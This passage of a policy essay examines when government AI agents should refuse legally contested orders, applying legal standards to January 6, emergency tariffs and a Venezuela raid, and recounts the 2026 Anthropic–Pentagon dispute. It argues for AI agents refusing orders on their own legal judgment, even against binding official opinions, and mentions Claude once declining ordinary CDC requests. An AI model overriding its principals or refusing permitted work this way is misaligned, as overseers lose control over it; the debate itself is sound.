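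Under the strictest standard, the agent would wait until a court or another final authority had settled the question. This would work well for the ballots, because the agent would keep printing them, and if a court later upheld the postponement, the state would only have wasted some paper.

Courts may never answer other questions. US federal courts decide real disputes and don't give advice on hypothetical ones. If the government can't act until a court rules, and nobody can sue until the government acts, the policy can't go ahead. Officials can sometimes avoid this by announcing an order well before it takes effect, so that the people it would harm have time to sue, but they can't announce a military raid that has to stay secret.

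An agent may also be unable to avoid acting. Pence, for example, had to preside on January 6 one way or another. The agent then needs a default, and the most natural one is to follow the existing statute and established practice until someone with authority changes them.

### The standards applied to three cases

The table shows what each standard would probably have meant for an AI agent asked to carry out the plan for January 6, the emergency tariffs or the Venezuela operation. It is based only on what people could have known at the time, so it excludes the later ruling against the tariffs.

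| Standard | Rejecting electors, January 6, 2021 | Emergency tariffs, February 1, 2025 | Venezuela operation, January 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any colorable argument | Perhaps allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A reasonable argument | Blocked | Allowed | Disputed |
| The agent's best view | Blocked | Uncertain, depending on method | Probably blocked |
| Court prediction | Blocked | Uncertain | No usable answer |
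| Threshold based on the stakes | Blocked | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| An authoritative ruling | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the most permissive standard might have allowed the January 6 plan. A lenient agent might have found a colorable basis for rejecting electors in the Twelfth Amendment's silence on who counts the votes, although Jacob did not. By his account, even Eastman conceded that the Supreme Court would unanimously reject the idea. The choice of *L* and *B* hardly matters, because a plan so unlikely to be lawful would fail whether the required probability were 50 percent or 90 percent.

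The tariffs were a much closer question in February 2025. The ruling on Nixon's tariff favored them, but the major questions doctrine and the statute's silence about tariffs counted against them, so competent lawyers could reasonably have disagreed. An agent that thought the tariffs 55 percent likely to be lawful would have helped if *L* equaled *B*, but not if *L* was three times *B*. The higher figure seems more realistic, because the government could repay importers but not everyone who had paid higher prices. A firm commitment to automatic refunds would have strengthened the case for helping.

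Venezuela is the hardest of the three to classify, partly because of how the OLC worded its conclusion. AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) quotes the office's statement that the operation would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense." But Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out that elsewhere the office wrote only that the President "likely could conclude" this. In another passage, quoted by KEYT, it said he "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the raid. That is weaker than saying the raid is lawful. An agent that relied on it would be acting on some lawyers' view that the President could reasonably think the raid was lawful.

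The OLC's earlier opinions on which operations fall short of war also gave the raid less support than the office suggested. The office approved sending troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombardment would come first, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela plan combined bombing with troops on the ground, and Just Security accuses the office of relying on what each precedent allowed while ignoring its limits. The office also thought that even losing the whole strike force would probably mean too few casualties for the operation to count as a war under the Constitution, and cited the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam for comparison.

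Supporters described the operation more narrowly. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve* presents it as the military helping federal officers carry out an arrest warrant in a heavily fortified compound. If the raid was essentially a short arrest, it looks less like a war, which makes the argument at least colorable and perhaps reasonable. But the planners expected significant armed resistance from another country's forces, and neither the courts nor Congress have ever endorsed the OLC's test. An agent weighing these points would probably have concluded that the President needed Congress's approval, unless it gave great weight to what past presidents had done.

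Predicting a court's decision would have been little help, because judges would probably have declined to hear the case. Comparing the stakes is more useful. Deaths in a raid are irreversible, so *L* was high. Asking Congress might have lost the military the advantage of surprise, but the OLC acknowledged that commanders had not reported a direct or imminent threat to US forces. If *L* was nine times *B*, the agent would have needed 90 percent confidence, and the OLC's hedged wording doesn't support that much confidence.

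### Contested acts that turned out well

Strict standards favor whatever the government is already doing. An agent that waited for a court ruling would not have helped carry out the Iran hostage deal, which the Supreme Court later upheld. An agent that tried to predict how the courts would rule might have helped, because presidents had long made similar settlements.

Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus is a harder example. In April 1861, with Congress out of session and rebels threatening to cut off Washington, Lincoln let the army detain people along the rail routes to the capital without having to justify it to a judge. The next month Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could authorize this, and Lincoln did not comply. Congress authorized it in 1863, and many people have since defended what Lincoln did.

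The Constitution allows habeas corpus to be suspended during a rebellion but doesn't specify who may order it, so Lincoln's argument that he could was reasonable. An agent using court prediction would have had to stop after Taney's ruling, if not before. Under the formula, the danger of losing the capital made *B* very large, although imprisoning people without judicial review made *L* large too. The stakes-based threshold could therefore have allowed an emergency measure that a rule of waiting would have blocked. But officials planning a power grab also claim that disaster is near, and an agent may have little time to check the claim.

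*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes the worry about rigid obedience seriously, noting that some illegal acts, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, are excusable or even admirable. It also warns that AI systems that never challenged entrenched interpretations of law would create their own problems. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

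An AI agent's refusal need not prevent a good but legally contested act, because officials who disagree with the agent can still do the work themselves. The agent could also write the best argument for changing the law while refusing to act as if the change had already happened. This reasoning will become weaker, though, if agents take over so much of the government's work that people can no longer do it without them.

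Strict standards are also easier to justify for AI agents that work for the government than for those that help private citizens. Officials have force and public money behind them, while many admired lawbreakers were protesting against the government. Pattison and colleagues found that models already refuse most justified requests to evade bad rules. An agent could insist that an action is very likely lawful before helping an official shut down a newspaper, but be more flexible when helping a journalist get around a censor.

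### Eccentric views and false precision

An agent could guard against its own odd legal views by acting only when it believes an act is lawful and predicts that courts would agree. Suppose it would wrongly approve 20 percent of unlawful orders using either test alone. If the errors were independent, requiring both tests would reduce that to 4 percent. But the same model would apply both tests, so their errors would overlap and the rate would be between 4 and 20 percent.

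The extra check would also block more lawful orders. If each method wrongly rejected 20 percent of lawful orders, and the errors were again independent, the agent would reject 36 percent of them. When the methods disagree, the agent should therefore refer the question to a human lawyer and explain the disagreement, which O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to be able to do in hard cases. That lawyer must be independent of the official who gave the order, or the check will accomplish little.

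The numbers may mean little, as Rothman suspected even in tax practice. Models also tend to be overconfident. In the forecasting test described earlier, the best-calibrated model was overconfident by an average of 12 points. If an agent were overconfident by the same amount, a reported 95 percent would correspond to about 83 percent, which is below a 90 percent threshold.

An agent often doesn't need an exact probability if it can check whether its decision changes across the plausible range. For the January 6 plan, it would refuse at any probability from zero to 50 percent. For the tariffs, a realistic range might be 35 to 60 percent, so a 50 percent threshold gives no clear answer, but a 75 percent threshold does. When the range includes the threshold, the agent should say it doesn't know and refuse to take any irreversible step.

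An AI may also lack the facts it needs to judge legality. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), large language models write fluent, confident answers whether or not the evidence justifies them. Most tests of legal AI don't detect this, because they give the model all the relevant information and check only whether it reaches the right conclusion. Government lawyers rarely have all the relevant information. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* observes that the OLC answers only the questions the White House asks, on the facts the White House presents. An AI agent in the same position could reason perfectly and still approve an unlawful order. It should state which facts its answer depends on and refuse to guess the important ones.

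### Legality and legitimacy

An order can pass any of these standards and still be illegitimate, for example if it lawfully removes the last person able to check an official's power. An unlawful act can also be right. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that a well-designed AI should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and treats obedience to law as a minimum for ethical behavior. But it also warns that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the values of AI developers for a related reason, since democratic legislatures enact laws and nobody elects the developers. This is a good reason not to let an agent break the law whenever it thinks the result would be more legitimate. It is a much weaker reason to make the agent carry out every lawful order, because an agent that declines to help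 has not overridden anyone's law. Legality should therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an agent to help an official take more power.

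## Who decides what the law is when an AI and a government disagree?

An AI agent that refuses an order as unlawful will often contradict the government's lawyers as well as the official who gave the order. Suppose a president postpones an election, the attorney general signs an opinion approving this, and an official tells a federal agency's AI agent to cut off money that states need to hold the election on time. The agency's human employees have to treat the opinion as correct. Whether the agent should do the same depends on where the opinion gets its authority.

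### How one reading binds the executive branch

Article II requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which requires deciding what they mean. Jack Goldsmith explained in *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* (Executive Functions, February 2025) that the president's interpretation binds everyone else in the executive branch because the Constitution gives the president both this duty and the executive power. Presidents are busy and often aren't lawyers, so they usually delegate the work to the attorney general, who by custom delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The executive branch has more than 20,000 lawyers, and those outside the Justice Department generally have to follow its view. The president can overrule the department but rarely does.

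That month Trump put this hierarchy in writing in Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." Employees may not advance a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States" in a regulation, guidance document or court case without authorization from the president or written authorization from the attorney general.

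The text leaves employees free to tell a superior that the official reading is wrong. It doesn't directly address an employee who refuses to act on that reading. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, but anyone who relies on that protection is betting that a tribunal will later reject the official reading.

The order doesn't literally cover an AI agent, because an agent is not an employee, but it does cover the people who deploy and instruct the agent. They could hardly let the agent announce a contrary reading of the law as the agency's position, though one that declined to act would not be announcing a position.

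Goldsmith considered the order's basic rule traditional but objected to how the administration was using it. With possible exceptions early in George W. Bush's presidency, every administration since Gerald Ford's had accepted that the president's lawyers should not be a rubber stamp. In Goldsmith's account, Trump's second administration was abandoning that commitment by choosing loyal lawyers, sidelining the OLC, resisting court orders, and issuing directives that fixed the law in advance. The order on birthright citizenship, for example, bound every agency to the president's own reading of the law.

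The authority to interpret a law differs from the authority to ignore it, so this could still be lawless even if the Constitution makes the president the executive branch's final interpreter. Goldsmith compared the president to judges, who have the judicial power under the Constitution but whom nobody would think acted properly if they decided cases without regard to the law. He was writing only five weeks into the term, however, and relied partly on what people had told him about the OLC. In any case, an OLC opinion binds the same people whether the office's lawyers are independent or compliant.

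### The dilemma

If a government's AI agents must accept official interpretations of the law, a single legal opinion can lead all of them to treat an order as lawful. Suppose a plan needs 100 officials to take one step each, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing despite the opinion. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If the officials are replaced by 100 copies of one model that must accept the opinion, the chance is 100 percent.

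Letting the model disagree restores only part of the protection. If the model has a 5 percent chance of rejecting the opinion and all 100 copies reason alike, there is a 95 percent chance that they all comply and a 5 percent chance that they all refuse. These figures exaggerate the contrast with human officials, because officials influence each other and a plan can survive some refusals. But a minority of officials can still stop a plan that most of their colleagues go along with. Copies that reason alike lose this safeguard because none of them would dissent when the rest comply.

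If a model is allowed to reject official interpretations of the law, a mistaken model could block a lawful program at every agency on the same day. Voters can't remove an AI company or its model the way they can remove a president who misreads the law.

The official interpretation may itself come from an AI. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, predicts that presidents will consult a model built for the Oval Office, perhaps with separate agents for analyzing the law and criticizing plans. He notes that most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. He also asks whether Article II requires presidents to exercise independent judgment. If it doesn't, one model could write an interpretation, the president could adopt it without reading it, and every other government model would then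 have to accept it.

### Courts, branches or Congress

Under judicial supremacy, the courts have the last word on what the law is. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1803 that judges have the duty "to say what the law is." In 1958, when Arkansas officials resisted school desegregation, the Supreme Court held that its readings of the Constitution bind even officials who were not parties to the case. An AI agent that followed this view would obey a court's ruling over the attorney general's opinion. But as Executive Functions points out, courts can't review most of what the executive branch does. Judicial supremacy therefore gives an agent little help before a court has ruled, which is when a colorable opinion is most useful.

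Departmentalists hold that each branch interprets the Constitution for itself. Andrew Jackson acted on this view in 1832, when he vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the national bank because he thought the bank was unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court had upheld it. The law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen went much further in a 1994 article, *The Most Dangerous Branch*, arguing that a president may decline to enforce a court judgment that he believes is legally wrong. Most departmentalists, however, think a president must obey the judgment in a particular case but need not adopt the court's reasoning elsewhere.

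Departmentalism gives interpretive authority to branches of government, and an AI agent isn't a branch. An agent working for the executive would presumably adopt the president's reading, while a copy working for Congress would adopt Congress's. Lawyers in the two branches already disagree in this way. Paulsen's version of departmentalism is much more dangerous when the subordinates are AI agents. A president who defies a court today needs officials who will defy it too, but agents designed to follow the president's view of every judgment would never refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that government AI might comply with court orders automatically.

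Congress could instead pass a statute requiring the government's AI agents to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They are unsure whether it would intrude on the president's authority. If an agent had to reject an interpretation that binds every human in its agency, Congress would be giving software a power it has not given the attorney general's own staff. But Congress already decides what agencies may buy and makes certain acts by officials a crime. A statute that barred AI agents from specific acts, such as cutting off election funds without a court's approval, would be easier to defend than one that required them to ignore the president's legal views in general.

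O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge could redirect every law-following system in the government, and propose a randomly chosen panel of judges instead. Suppose 10 percent of judges would issue an extreme order. Someone who can choose where to sue may be able to find one of them. If the court draws three judges at random and two must agree, the chance of the extreme order is 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³, or about 3 percent. But a panel protects only against minority views. If 60 percent of judges shared a mistake, a random panel of three would make it about 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single judge.

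### "All lawful uses"

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over who may limit the military's use of AI. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military used a version of Claude under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not shut the model off or see how the department used it.

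In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

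Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address," and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department objected to terms that constrained it more than the law did. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told it that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company," as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

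Both sides had a point. A commander can't reasonably wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. But a company that declines to sell something for a particular use hasn't taken command of the military, which can buy from someone else.

Other companies were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater," though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

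The disputed phrase matters because somebody has to decide which uses are lawful. Inside the executive branch, that is the president, the attorney general or the OLC. If the OLC wrote a merely colorable opinion approving a surveillance program, officials would treat the program as lawful, and the company would have to persuade a court that it wasn't. Anthropic's two prohibitions would have applied whatever the OLC concluded. That protected against weak legal opinions, but it also meant the prohibitions could rule out legal operations, which is why the department disliked them.

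Anthropic and the government were therefore not really disagreeing about what the law was. Claude had not refused a military order, either. The closest episode was in 2025, when it declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked with the agency to fix it.

### What the courts decided

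On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth's department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to lawsuits in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it, denied it a chance to respond, and misused a statute about sabotage by an adversary. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

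Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to forbid a military contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defense.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the danger of courts managing the military's access to AI during a war outweighed the risk of financial harm to one company. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered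 by a 2018 procurement law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no constitutional violation, so the two courts disagree about more than the details of two statutes.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the rehearing. Morse based the prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

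Neither court decided who determines whether a particular military use is lawful. But the D.C. Circuit case could affect AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes fail to do what officials want. If the government can treat that as a security risk, a company that builds such a model could lose its federal business, unless Congress has required the design.

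### What each remedy does to a colorable opinion

Contract terms are only one way to keep a weak legal opinion from controlling a government's AI systems. The table compares four others.

| Remedy | Effect on a merely colorable opinion | How officials could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the opinion | It still takes effect, but critics can expose its weaknesses | Classify it, or act before anyone responds |
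| Have a second body review it | It fails if the reviewers insist on the best view of the law | Appoint friendly reviewers or overrule them |
| Let the AI refuse and refer the order to a person | The agent doesn't act unless that person approves | Send the order to a loyal official |
| Suspend the order until a court rules | It has no effect until judges accept it | Claim an emergency exception |

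Publishing the government's legal opinions is the easiest remedy to adopt and does the least to stop an order. Critics could attack the Office of Legal Counsel's published opinion on presidential records, but the White House acted on it anyway. Publication would help more if agencies also designed their AI agents not to rely on opinions the agents can't examine. Then an official couldn't get an agent to act just by telling it that the office had approved.

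A second body could stop a colorable opinion before anyone acted on it. Bruce Ackerman has proposed a tribunal inside the executive branch, with nine members serving staggered twelve-year terms, to judge whether the president's actions are legal. If it required only a colorable assessment, as the Ninth Circuit did in the first Los Angeles appeal, it would approve nearly everything. If it could bind the president, it would face the constitutional objection that O'Keefe and colleagues raise about their own statute. That objection would be weaker if the tribunal could only publish its disagreement.

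Refusal with referral puts a person back into the decision. That person can be prosecuted, can resign, and may know things the agent doesn't. But if the person works in the executive branch, Executive Order 14215 binds them to the attorney general's opinion too, so the referral may lead back to the opinion the agent doubted. Ideally, then, the reviewer should work outside the executive branch. The agent should also refer few cases, because a reviewer who receives hundreds a day will soon approve them automatically.

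Suspension is the only one of the four remedies that makes a colorable opinion useless until a judge agrees with it. Like any rule that requires waiting for a ruling, it also delays lawful orders, and it can't help with secret raids or disputes that no court will hear. It fits the election example well because the agent would keep sending money to the states, and a randomly chosen panel could rule within days. For a disputed grant or a new reporting rule, publication and an ordinary lawsuit would usually be enough.

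Congress could make these safeguards a condition of agencies' AI funding. DiNapoli suggests such a condition for a president's own model, requiring it to keep records of its prompts and outputs. The president could veto such a bill, and lawyers would dispute how far Congress may go. Companies could put similar terms in their contracts without Congress, but the government can replace a company that insists on them, as the Defense Department set out to do with Anthropic.
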